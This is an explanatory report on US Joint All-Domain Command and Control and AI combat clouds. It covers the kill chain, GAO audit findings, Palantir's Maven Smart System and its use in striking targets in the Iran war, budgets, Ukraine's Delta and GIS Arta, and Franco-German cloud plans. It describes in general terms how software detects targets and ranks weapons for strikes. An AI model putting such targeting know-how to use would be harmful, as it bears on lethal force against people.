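# Joint All-Domain Command and Control and AI combat clouds that match targets to weapons

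## What JADC2 is and how it came about

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Department of Defense's effort to let forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace share data and act on it together. The effort began in 2019. In 2023 the department added allies to the plan and renamed it Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). This report uses JADC2 throughout.

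Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to carry out a mission. It includes choosing a bridge to destroy, ordering an air wing to destroy it and finding out whether the bridge fell. A domain is one of the five settings of military operations: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. "Joint" means that more than one service takes part, and "combined" means that allies do too.

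A sensor is anything that gathers information about its surroundings, such as a radar, a satellite camera or a drone. A shooter is any unit or platform that can act on a target, which includes jamming aircraft and cyber units as well as artillery batteries.

### The kill chain and the swivel chair

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A target might be a truck that carries an anti-ship missile, hides in a wood, drives out to fire and drives off again.

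1. Find: a radar satellite picks up a large vehicle on a forest road that was empty yesterday.
2. Fix: a drone flies over, gets exact coordinates and a picture clear enough to identify a launcher.
3. Track: the truck moves, and the drone stays with it.
4. Target: staff officers choose a weapon, check for civilians and friendly troops nearby, make sure the rules allow a strike and get a commander's approval.
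5. Engage: a destroyer offshore fires a missile.
6. Assess: the drone looks again. If the launcher still works, the staff start over.

A satellite, a drone and a destroyer may well belong to three different organisations, each with its own software. The satellite's report may be classified at a level that the ship's network cannot receive, and the drone's data may come in a format that the ship's computers cannot read, so a person has to transfer the information. In *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how data reaches an operations centre from several systems on several displays, and analysts type it by hand into another system. GAO calls this "swivel chair" analysis.

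If each transfer by hand takes four minutes and the chain needs three of them, the typing takes twelve minutes, and a launcher that stays in the open for ten has gone. Isolated data is a bigger problem for AI than the delay. According to the department's own modernisation strategy, as GAO reports it, military organisations cannot use analytics or AI tools effectively on the data that flows into these centres while it remains isolated.

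JADC2's planners instead want a kill web, a network in which any suitable sensor can form a kill chain with any suitable shooter as needed. If the destroyer has run out of missiles, an aircraft can fire without anyone having to copy the coordinates again.

### From network-centric warfare to twelve functions

The ambition behind JADC2 is older than its name. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued for "network-centric warfare" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, saying that a force draws its power more from the links between its ships, aircraft and headquarters than from any one of them. The Pentagon then planned a department-wide network, the Global Information Grid, but in 2006 GAO reported that the department's management was poorly suited to building it. In 2025 GAO judged that the Pentagon's attempts to connect systems or build unified networks had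 often failed. The department had mostly bought the best individual weapons and given less thought to whether they could exchange data with each other.

According to GAO, the fresh start in 2019 came about because most units could not get enough data to identify and quickly act on a large number of targets, and because the services kept building separate tools with too little regard for the need to share data. In January 2020 the deputy defense secretary set up a cross-functional team with members from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands (the 11 headquarters that run US operations by region or function). The team could coordinate and make recommendations, while the services continued their own projects. The Army had Project Convergence, the Navy had Project Overmatch, and the Air Force was working on its Advanced Battle Management System.

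A strategy and an implementation plan followed in March 2022. The strategy centered on three functions, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". Sensing means gathering data from every domain and sharing it. Making sense means turning that data into an understanding of what is happening and what the enemy may do next. Acting means making a decision and getting it to the forces that will carry it out. These functions cover the kill chain, but they apply just as well to moving fuel or evacuating a base.

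The Pentagon renamed JADC2 to CJADC2 in 2023. Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, reported that Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, explained the new name as a signal that the United States always fights alongside allies. In February 2024 the department announced that it had a "minimum viable" version, a software industry term for the smallest product that does something useful. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, traced this version to the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials run by the same office. Officials also intended the announcement as a signal to China. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, described China's Multi-Domain Precision Warfare concept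 as either its own version of JADC2 or a countermeasure to it.

Viable by what measure was hard to say, because the department had not yet written down what JADC2 systems had to do. It did so in October 2024, when the cross-functional team finished an "initial capabilities document", the Pentagon's term for a statement of gaps and requirements. GAO lists 12 functions from it in four groups:

| Required capability | Functions |
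|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation across all domains | 1. Take in, process, store, analyse and display data from the military and the intelligence agencies. 2. Estimate the people available in an area and spot shortfalls. 3. Keep continuous track of targets across domains and over time. |
| Planning, including targeting | 4. Bring together the joint force's actions for decision-makers. 5. Generate courses of action and select the best. 6. Fit plans and actions to those of higher headquarters. |
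| Direction of forces | 7. Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement. 8. Pass mission orders down to subordinate commanders and partners. 9. Monitor whether the forces achieve their objectives. |
| Operations with allies | 10. Share data with allies smoothly. 11. Include what allies can do in courses of action. 12. Inform and direct allied commands and forces. |

A course of action is a proposed plan for which forces do what, in what order, to reach a stated aim. A system that fully met Function 5 would propose such plans and choose among them.

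### Why "every sensor to every shooter" went

In the early years, the Defense Department promoted JADC2 with the slogan "connect every sensor to every shooter." A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

Some arithmetic helps explain "unrealistic". A military with 200 kinds of sensor and 50 kinds of weapon would need 200 × 50 = 10,000 links if its engineers built a separate one for each pair, and every new kind of sensor would add 50 more. If all the systems used one shared data format, each kind would need only one adapter, or 250 in total, but the services, their contractors and the intelligence agencies would all have to accept that standard, and they have not. Most of the 10,000 links would also be useless, since a howitzer crew, for example, has little use for data from a sonar buoy that listens for submarines.

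The slogan is "unhelpful" because it leaves out the commanders who decide whether to strike at all, and most of a headquarters' daily work, which is supply, movement and planning. Only a few of the 12 functions of 2024 concern the path from a sensor to a weapon. The cross-functional team later said in its own briefings that JADC2 is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter", and GAO now writes of connecting "selected" assets. The old description still appears in the press. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, for instance, describes JADC2 as a network that joins all sensors and shooters.

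The same briefings emphasized that JADC2 is a concept, not a single machine. A new fighter jet programme has a budget, a delivery date and a required range, all of which an auditor can check. JADC2 has no such benchmarks and, by the team's own description, no single end state, so no one can ever show that it is late. There is a sensible reason for this approach, which is that the military already owns hundreds of systems that matter for command and control, cannot replace them all at once, and needs a common idea to guide upgrades and purchases over many years.

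### What GAO found in 2025

GAO audited JADC2 from December 2022 to April 2025 and interviewed officials at all 11 combatant commands. Its main finding was that the department still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. The cross-functional team had written a strategy, an implementation plan, a reference architecture, a reference design, a posture review, two campaign plans and the requirements document. GAO welcomed the requirements document as a clearer target than anything before it, but concluded that none of the documents specified what an organisation should buy or how to measure its progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own work fitted into JADC2. Air Force officials and some officials at the commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

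Meanwhile, the regional commands kept building their own systems. Central Command and European Command had separate systems for sharing information with allies. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had a network for planning long-range strikes, and its officials told GAO that they needed guidance on which JADC2 efforts should come first. GAO warned that without clear direction, the department would reach its goal slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

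GAO's second finding was that few people outside the experiments heard of their successes. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had run 12 Global Information Dominance experiments, about one every three months, on working networks with live data. One of them joined two large data systems so that planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed course of action. Staff had previously collected the operational plan and the logistics separately and combined them in documents and slides. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps ran its own series, Scarlet Dragon, and reported making 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment. Accounts of these successes come mostly from officials who ran or used the experiments, so the results are best treated as promising. Corps officials said that similar units would struggle to repeat their work because there were no written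 guidelines.

Officials also knew of nobody working on some obstacles, including overly strict classification of information, and JADC2's leaders told the auditors that these problems were outside their responsibilities.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department set up a framework, share the lessons and deal with the main obstacles. The department accepted the last two recommendations in full and the first in part. It replied that its existing review process, capability portfolio management, would, as it matured, give the defense secretary the necessary information. GAO agreed that this could largely work, though the department had not fully applied the process to JADC2 at the time of the audit.

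It is unclear how much central planning would help. The Global Information Grid was centrally planned and went badly, while one of the better results GAO found came from a single corps improving its own tools. GAO asked for measurable goals, not a master design, and the officials it interviewed wanted guidance that was "meaningful and flexible". Even a loose, experimental approach probably needs goals, since somebody has to decide which experiments to copy.

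### Maven becomes the programme

The department then chose a product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting and command. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a programme of record, which means it has its own protected line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the memo puts the Army in charge of the contracts, moves oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the new status.

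*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven's user base had already grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who linked the rise to the war with Iran. All the combatant commands use it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If he is right, Maven has done more than any strategy paper to reduce the need for staff to switch between separate systems. However, his count is loose, and he heads the office that runs the software.

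The US military services are still building separate systems. In October 2026 the Air Force was folding more than 50 programmes for its own battle network into one contract vehicle worth up to $4.5 billion, while the Army pursued a different command system with the company Anduril, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force folds 50 programs into $4.5B Megatron vehicle*. Integration with at least one important ally, South Korea, is at the stage of talks. In November the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US forces in the country discussed how to share intelligence in real time, including a method that releases data automatically according to a user's clearance, role and mission, The Korea Times reported in *Korea, US discuss facilitating joint all-domain operations at high-level military meeting* (2026).

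JADC2 and Maven have become harder for outsiders to follow. Over the summer the Pentagon put an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, in charge of Maven. When asked at the time how far JADC2 had spread across the commands, an official did not answer directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November an anonymous source had said Solsbury had left the post, and that the Pentagon would not say who held it. The Pentagon's frontier AI office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered federal agencies to use that term for AI, and its website named only its two top officials. Nearly two months after the deadline for Maven to become a programme of record, Vincent still described that status as something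 leaders had directed the department to reach, and did not say whether Maven had reached it.

### The money

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested over $2 billion for Mission Command Applications, the budget line that pays for joint command software, licences and engineering support. DefenseScoop reports planned spending on the same line of about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, so the request is more than eight times the 2026 figure. The department plans to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, for a five-year total of at least $9.6 billion. These sums are not directly comparable with the $1.4 billion that GAO gives for JADC2 in the 2025 request, because GAO counted activities across the whole department.

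About three quarters of the 2027 request, more than $1.5 billion, is for wider access to Maven. That one-year sum exceeds the ceiling on Palantir's entire Maven contract, which runs to 2029. The department raised that ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. The Army has a separate $10 billion framework agreement with the company. Officials had already told GAO they feared the department could become locked in to certain vendors.

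As of early December 2026, Congress had not funded the Pentagon's request for joint command software. The House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.072 trillion defence bill in June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. Senate appropriators released a draft with nearly the same total in mid-November, but their chair had not said whether or when the committee would debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*. Neither bill is law. The government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, and the White House has sent Congress its requests for another, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. One analyst quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* expects the full-year defence bill to slip to early 2027, by which time Democrats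 will control both chambers. The Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee wants to hold total defence spending to $1 trillion. A stopgap normally keeps a programme at the previous year's rate unless Congress grants an exemption, and for joint command software that rate would be about an eighth of what the Pentagon requested.

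## What a combat cloud consists of, and which systems qualify

A combat cloud is the shared data, networks and software through which forces in several domains see the same picture and coordinate their actions. The nearest US equivalent is Maven, which would receive most of the joint software money that Congress has yet to approve. Governments and companies use the term loosely. Reuters' *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air defence data project to be outlined* (2026) describes it as data links between warplanes and related software. Dumont's *Combat Cloud* (2026) summarises an appeal by fourteen French and German researchers, who also included satellite links and everything else through which sensors, shooters and decision-makers exchange data in real time. Éric Trappier, who heads the French aircraft maker Dassault, doubts that the idea has much substance. According to Dumont, he thinks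 armed forces instead need a command system that gets information to weapons at every level.

Trappier's complaint is fair as a criticism of the word "cloud", which obscures how much ordinary equipment is involved. Dividing that equipment into five layers makes it easier to see what it does.

1. Sensors and shooters: the drones, radars, satellites, guns, ships and jammers at the edges of the network.
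2. Communications: the radios, satellite links and cables that carry messages between them.
3. The common data layer: software that converts incoming reports into a shared format, labels who may see them and makes them available to other programs.
4. Applications: programs that use the data, for example to find vehicles in images, keep tracks up to date or list the weapons within range.
5. Users: analysts, planners, commanders and crews, each with permission to see some things and order others.

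The common data layer can be spread across separate databases. The Pentagon's AI office set out in 2023 to build a single system that would connect its data sources, then changed course under new leadership. Its officials told GAO that the department will have no single repository or integration layer. They now want a computing environment in which each organisation keeps its own data and others can reach it.

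### One report, up and down the layers

Suppose a drone films a missile boat under camouflage nets in a cove. The drone's software marks the shape as a probable boat, and the drone sends a short report with the object's type, coordinates, time, confidence and a small image. A relay aircraft passes the report over a satellite link to a headquarters.

In the data layer, a converter rewrites the report in the shared format and attaches a security label. The layer also holds a satellite radar detection from the same cove an hour earlier. One application works out whether the two reports concern the same boat and updates its track (the next section explains how). Another lists the units that could act against the boat: a shore battery 90 kilometres away, a jet 12 minutes away and an aircraft that could jam the boat's radar. An analyst opens the image and agrees that it shows a missile boat. The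 commander chooses the jet.

The order then travels down through the same layers. Software turns it into a message that the jet's cockpit display can read, and the radio network delivers it. The drone stays to film the result and sends a new report back up through the layers.

### What has to run near the front

Data centres suit work that needs a lot of computing power or data from a whole region. Other work has to happen close to the sensor, because the link to the data centre may be slow or down. If jamming cuts a drone's link to 10 kilobits per second, a minute of video recorded at 4 megabits per second takes more than six and a half hours to send. A 50-kilobyte image takes 40 seconds, and a 200-byte text report takes less than a fifth of a second. A drone that can recognise a boat with its own software can therefore still report it quickly when the link is too slow for video.

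| Task | Where it normally runs | What a cut-off unit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training the programs that recognise objects | Data centre | A trained program, loaded beforehand |
| Storing months of imagery | Data centre | Maps and recent images of its own area |
| Finding objects in live video | The drone or a nearby vehicle | The same equipment, with power |
| Combining tracks from a whole region | Data centre | A local picture, showing the age of every outside report |
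| Listing possible shooters | Data centre or headquarters | A list of weapons that it can still reach by radio |
| Approving a strike | Headquarters | Advance orders on who may approve what |

John Breitenbach of the software company RTI says in Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) that designers should assume from the start that edge systems will often lose contact. He recommends sending information by several paths, storing it when a link goes down and filling the gap when the link returns. He has products to sell, but the engineering is standard. However, stored messages show where a target has been much better than where it is now. If the missile boat leaves the cove at 30 kilometres an hour and the drone's last report arrives ten minutes late, the boat could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of the reported position, an area of up to 79 square kilometres.

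The Pentagon is short of computing power, both in data centres and near the troops. Harper reports that James Mazol, the research official who gave Maven's user figures, said the department cannot train AI models on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build government-owned data centres that contractors would run. Mazol also wants computing in the regions where the military expects to fight, including containerised units close to the troops.

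### From chain to web

These layers let a force replace a fixed kill chain with a kill web. At an Army symposium in May 2026, retired general Neil Thurgood put this shift first among three trends in command and control, according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026).

A force is more likely to have a working chain if it has several of each component and can use them in any combination. If a drone, a radio link and a missile battery each work 80% of the time, independently of one another, a fixed chain that needs all three works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. With three drones, two links and three batteries that can be used in any combination, the probability that at least one drone works is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the same is true of the batteries. For the links, it is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The force therefore has a working chain 0.992 × 0.96 × 0.992, or about 94%, of the time.

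Real webs will do worse. Jamming often hits both links at once, so their failures are not independent. The web removes several weak points, but every combination now depends on the same data layer, which an enemy has good reason to attack. If that layer works only 90% of the time, the total drops from 94% to 85%.

### Three neighbours and three tests

Armed forces have had parts of a combat cloud for decades. One is the tactical data link, a radio network that carries short messages in fixed formats. Link 16, the main one in NATO, divides each second into 128 time slots, and each member transmits in its own slots. It resists jamming well and lets a fighter pilot see what a ship's radar detects. But it carries only around 30 to 115 kilobits per second in its usual settings, which is too little for video, and it keeps no store of data that a new program could search. A combat cloud would use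 Link 16 as part of its communications layer.

A map display, such as the phone app that shows soldiers each other's positions and the markers people have placed, gives everyone the same map but does not identify what is on it. A battle management system such as the US Navy's Aegis has more of the layers but serves mainly one service and one kind of fight. Aegis tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can match the ship's interceptors to them.

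Three tests separate a combat cloud from these neighbours:

1. Data from at least two domains reaches users in another without anyone retyping it.
2. Software builds a good part of the operational picture, by detecting objects or combining reports, so that people do not have to place every symbol.
3. Software proposes which shooter should act against a particular target.

Aegis met the second and third tests for air defence in the 1980s, so machines were already pairing targets with weapons then. The newer development is the attempt to do this across services and domains, using data collected for other purposes.

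### Maven: origins and data

Project Maven began in 2017 because the Pentagon had far more drone video than people to watch it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the problem with a 2022 estimate by the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main industry partner. Project Maven still includes work beyond Maven Smart System, notably the programs that recognise targets in imagery. Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those programs' detections, along with much other information.

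In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes this figure from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and intelligence reports. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) adds troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) put the text alone at about 6 million pages a day. That is roughly 70 pages a second, so people can read almost none of it.

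Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting such material and 3% analyzing it. That fits the "swivel chair" work that GAO saw, though the 97% sounds like a figure of speech.

### Maven: functions and workflow

Palantir's own documents, which CSIS reviewed, list six baseline functions and describe the list as incomplete:

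1. Battlespace management, which centres on a live map that all users share.
2. Target management, which keeps the targets and their progress towards a strike in order.
3. AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution, for operations that staffs prepare in advance.
4. Computer-vision detections, which are objects that software has found in images and video.
5. Machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff decide what they may release to which ally and send it.
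6. Generative AI, meaning language models that answer questions and draft text.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a computer-vision program finds a possible target in a live feed and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label and can correct it. The user selects the target, and a recommendation program proposes a ranked list of nearby aircraft or other weapons. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike. Drone or satellite feeds then show the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this process and moved the detections between them by hand.

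Maven therefore meets all three tests in wartime use. Officials told Terrill that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. It is harder to say how much of the work in each strike the software did. A demonstration shows a simple case with a clear target, and the total number of targets struck does not show how often staff accepted the software's first suggestion. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates.

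Many of Maven's users do no targeting. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands and its reserves on 1 October 2026, and has moved its situation reports into a Maven application. Transportation Command, which carries troops and cargo for the whole US military, put data scientists on its operations floor during the Iran war, and they built about 33 tools inside Maven in two weeks. One tool summarized the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. The command's data chief gave these figures to DefenseScoop, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no independent confirmation of them. About half of the tools are still in use, which is plausible for software written so quickly.

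### What the language models do

Computer vision puts the yellow box around a vehicle, and the recommendation program ranks the jets that could hit it. Neither task needs a language model. Language models came later, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects Maven to models from other companies. CSIS describes three tools built on the platform. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants that can use their organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build and test functions that use a language model.

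The role of language models in targeting is less clear. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. A Palantir video from 2023 shows an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed plans, but the company had not yet built those features. The evidence suggests that language models mostly help people query and summarise the data, and also help with some planning. The public record does not show how often a strike in Iran began with a model's suggestion.

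### The Joint Fires Network and the services

Indo-Pacific Command's network for long-range strikes, the Joint Fires Network, overlaps with Maven but carries data further towards the weapon. GAO describes a shared picture of targets with applications for planning and carrying out strikes across services and allies. *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (Blumenstein, 2025), an Air Force account, describes "machine-to-machine targeting and fire control", in which a headquarters system passes data to a weapon's system without a person copying it. GAO still called the network a prototype in April 2025. An Air Force office was due to take it over that October, and the Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for it and Maven together in fiscal 2027. It is unclear how many headquarters use the network today.

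The Air Force's own battle network is at an earlier stage in matching weapons to targets. At an event in Las Vegas in 2025, teams built AI tools for "match effectors", the step that picks the best available weapon for a target. Major General Bob Claude said that some of the resulting courses of action were viable and some were not, and that more time for testing would increase the viable share. The service is also still working out how to run an internet-style network between aircraft in flight, which Major General Luke Cropsey, who led the effort, said is harder to do than to describe.

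The Army is testing its Next Generation Command and Control system in two divisions, one in Hawaii and one in Colorado. On 5 October 2026, Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the system. Palantir's software forms part of the system's data layer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, so the Army's alternative to Maven partly depends on Palantir, which also supplies Maven. The Navy's Project Overmatch aims to keep scattered ships connected when an enemy disrupts their communications.

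Of these fields, missile defence may be the closest to automatically pairing targets with weapons across services. At the exercise Valiant Shield 2026, Lockheed Martin linked Army, Navy and Missile Defense Agency systems in one application that ranked possible responses to ballistic and hypersonic missiles, then sent directions to the weapons. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Showcases C2, Battle Management Capabilities* (2026) relays the company's account. The demonstration mixed live and simulated data, and it provides little evidence of how the application would perform against a real salvo.

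### Ukraine's Delta and GIS Arta

Ukraine built its systems during a war and with much less money. Delta grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone operators and programmers, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. Soldiers open it on a laptop, tablet or phone and see a map that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people on the ground. The government also allowed the defence ministry to host Delta's cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles cannot hit them. This protects the data but makes Delta more dependent on its connections to those servers.

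GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers began to develop after Russia's first invasion in 2014, concentrates on matching targets to weapons. A drone crew or an observer enters a target's position, and the software offers the target to gun, mortar or rocket launcher crews within range. Journalists have compared it to a taxi app. Its promoters say it cut the wait for artillery fire from about 20 minutes to about one.

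Delta is strongest as a shared picture and GIS Arta as a matching tool, and together they cover most of what the three tests require. Both were first built to meet soldiers' immediate needs, not as plans for all domains, and they spread because units found them useful. The XVIII Airborne Corps improved its own tools in a similar way in the United States.

### Allies on Maven

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations. A senior NATO commander has since told Politico that no real European alternative exists, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*.

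A US general told a conference in October that 2026 was the first year in which allies in the Pacific shared one operational picture with US forces. UA.News' *US Command Reports Common Operational Picture with Partners*, which summarises a Breaking Defense report, describes a network on which partners share data and planning tools at several levels of classification. Indo-Pacific Command held 17 exercises with 35 nations over the year and used the network in several of the large ones. Japanese personnel used Maven for the first time. Williams (2026) is a little more cautious in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network*, reporting that recent exercises suggest the Army and its foreign partners are moving closer to a single-screen system. Exercises leave out enemy jamming or include only as much as the organisers choose.

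### China's counterpart

Demarest described Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as either China's version of JADC2 or a countermeasure to it, and it could well be both. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military describes it as a "core operational concept" that Chinese forces began to discuss in 2021. Under this concept, a network that uses big data and AI would find the weak points in the American way of fighting, and forces from several domains would then strike them together. If that account is right, the shared data layer that makes a kill web possible would be among the most attractive targets. However, the account comes from a rival's defence department and describes a concept, so the three tests can't be applied. It doesn't show whether China has a working counterpart to Maven.

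### Europe keeps the cloud and drops the fighter

France, Germany and Spain had planned a Future Combat Air System in which a new fighter would fly with drones and share data through a combat cloud. Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who would control the fighter. Germany withdrew in June 2026, and on 10 June Chancellor Friedrich Merz recast the cooperation around a cloud for command and control over air, land, sea and space (Tran, 2026, *From Fighter to Cloud*). Merz, who had reason to promote the cloud after losing the fighter, later said it might matter much more in the long run than a new aircraft, according to dpa-AFX's *Berlin und Paris wollen an FCAS-Komponenten weiterarbeiten*.

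On 17 July, the two governments set out what remains. In the declaration of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026), they promised to define a "European collaborative combat standard" for fighters and drones, with an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces. They also agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone". Neither passage sets a budget or a date. According to Loeve, Murray and Mackenzie (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said the companies were still making progress on the cloud projects.

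Germany has moved faster on its own. In July its parliament approved the Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus, a project worth about €580 million that includes two experimental combat drones, ground stations, software for autonomous flight and a reference architecture that the state will own. The Munich company Helsing leads a consortium that includes Hensoldt, Rohde & Schwarz, MBDA and Diehl. On 4 November Helsing handed the source code of the project's operating system to the German procurement office, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026).

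Dumont had argued the day before the July declaration that such steps had already decided the matter. Germany had restricted the tender to companies in Germany, although the French firm Thales was supposed to lead the joint work on the cloud. Any later agreement, in his view, would amount to France joining a German design. He also expected the summit not to mention the subject. He was largely wrong about that, because the declaration promised a common standard, but it did not open the German project to French firms. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French Air and Space Force, told parliament in October that France must "absolutely continue" the joint work with Germany and others, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). France now plans its own fighter for 2040.

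By the three tests, the systems compare as follows in early December 2026:

| System | Shares data across domains | Builds the picture by machine | Proposes pairings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Yes | Yes | Yes | In wide use, including in war |
| Joint Fires Network | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Supports them; degree unclear | Prototype in 2025; present use unclear |
| Air Force battle network | Partly | Partly | In experiments | In development |
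| Army Next Generation Command and Control | Partly | Partly | Unclear | On trial in two divisions |
| Delta | Yes | Partly | Not its main purpose | In wide use in war |
| GIS Arta | Partly: drones to artillery | No | Yes | In use in war |
| Multi-Domain Precision Warfare | Stated aim | Stated aim | Unclear | Concept |
| Franco-German combat cloud | Planned | Planned | Unclear | Standard still to be defined |

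### Why the systems are hard to join

One obstacle is incompatible data formats. GAO found that full command of a battle would require linking hundreds of critical systems, many of which were built for a single service. If one system writes a latitude as 34 degrees 30 minutes and another reads it as 34.30 degrees, the target's recorded position shifts by a fifth of a degree, or about 22 kilometres. The intelligence agencies also have their own data standards and often do not share their data with the wider Defense Department.

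Closed interfaces make such problems harder to fix. An application programming interface, or API, is the agreed means by which one program requests data from another. When a contractor owns the interface's design, the government may be unable to connect a rival's program or make an update without the contractor's help. The usual remedy is a modular open architecture, which lets the government replace one part without rebuilding the rest. GAO reported in January 2025 that several weapons programmes had not taken full advantage of this approach, partly because the Pentagon gave them too little incentive.

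Classification blocks data that would otherwise flow. The NOFORN label bars release to foreign nationals, and staff find it hard to remove even when release would serve American interests. Officials told GAO that a secret database with this label is critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain, but neither country may see it. Allies must also agree to share with one another. If Australia and Japan have no agreement between them, the United States cannot put both into the same data-sharing network, even if it has an agreement with each. The 35 nations in Indo-Pacific Command's exercises form 595 such pairs (35 × 34 ÷ 2).

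Software can do some of this work. Maven's disclosure function tracks requests and sends approved products to partners automatically. The new Pacific network follows a "zero trust" approach, checking each user and device instead of trusting everyone already inside. Governments still have to agree on the release rules that software applies, and GAO concluded that this needs attention from senior leaders.

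Dependence on one vendor is harder to judge because it has benefits. Commands that use the same product need fewer converters, but the customer may find it hard to switch vendors later. Officials worried about this when they saw how heavily the Pentagon's experiments relied on one contractor's AI software, and GAO has found that such dependence can raise licence costs considerably.

Maven used Anthropic's Claude, the first leading language model on classified networks. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over what the military could use Claude for, the department could not quickly switch to another model. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," said Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, according to CSIS. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Palantir's software may work with any model, as the company says, but by Michael's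 account, connecting a new one to a classified system took a lot of work.

The Pentagon's general answer is Open DAGIR, a 2024 scheme in which it is to provide common infrastructure and license applications from different companies to run on it. A Marine Corps message that Vincent quotes also describes Maven as government-owned, with data and interfaces that belong to the department. Owning the data would make it easier to leave Palantir, but the Pentagon would still need to replace the programs that work on the data. Defense One reported Stanley as saying that he prefers to license software rather than own it.

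Germany has gone further by taking possession of the source code. Different suppliers should be able to add or replace modules in the new operating system, according to UA.News' *Helsing transfers combat systems software to Germany*. The arrangement gives the state a right that few military customers have, but using it will require programmers who understand the code.

The French armed forces promote Arcadia, an AI command platform, as an alternative to Maven, according to LB.ua. The July declaration names it, together with "comparable German solutions", as a possible basis for the European backbone. Euronews' *Frankreich testet KI-Kommandosystem bei NATO-Manöver* (2026) reported that France also tested an AI command system as an alternative to the American one in a NATO exercise in June. The German armed forces have excluded Palantir from the procurement of their defence cloud.

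These projects would make Europe less dependent on an American company, but they could also recreate the problem that combat clouds are supposed to solve, because a German operating system, a French command platform and NATO's Maven would be three more systems that need a common format. The shared standard that France and Germany have promised is therefore the most important part of their plan, although it is the least developed so far.

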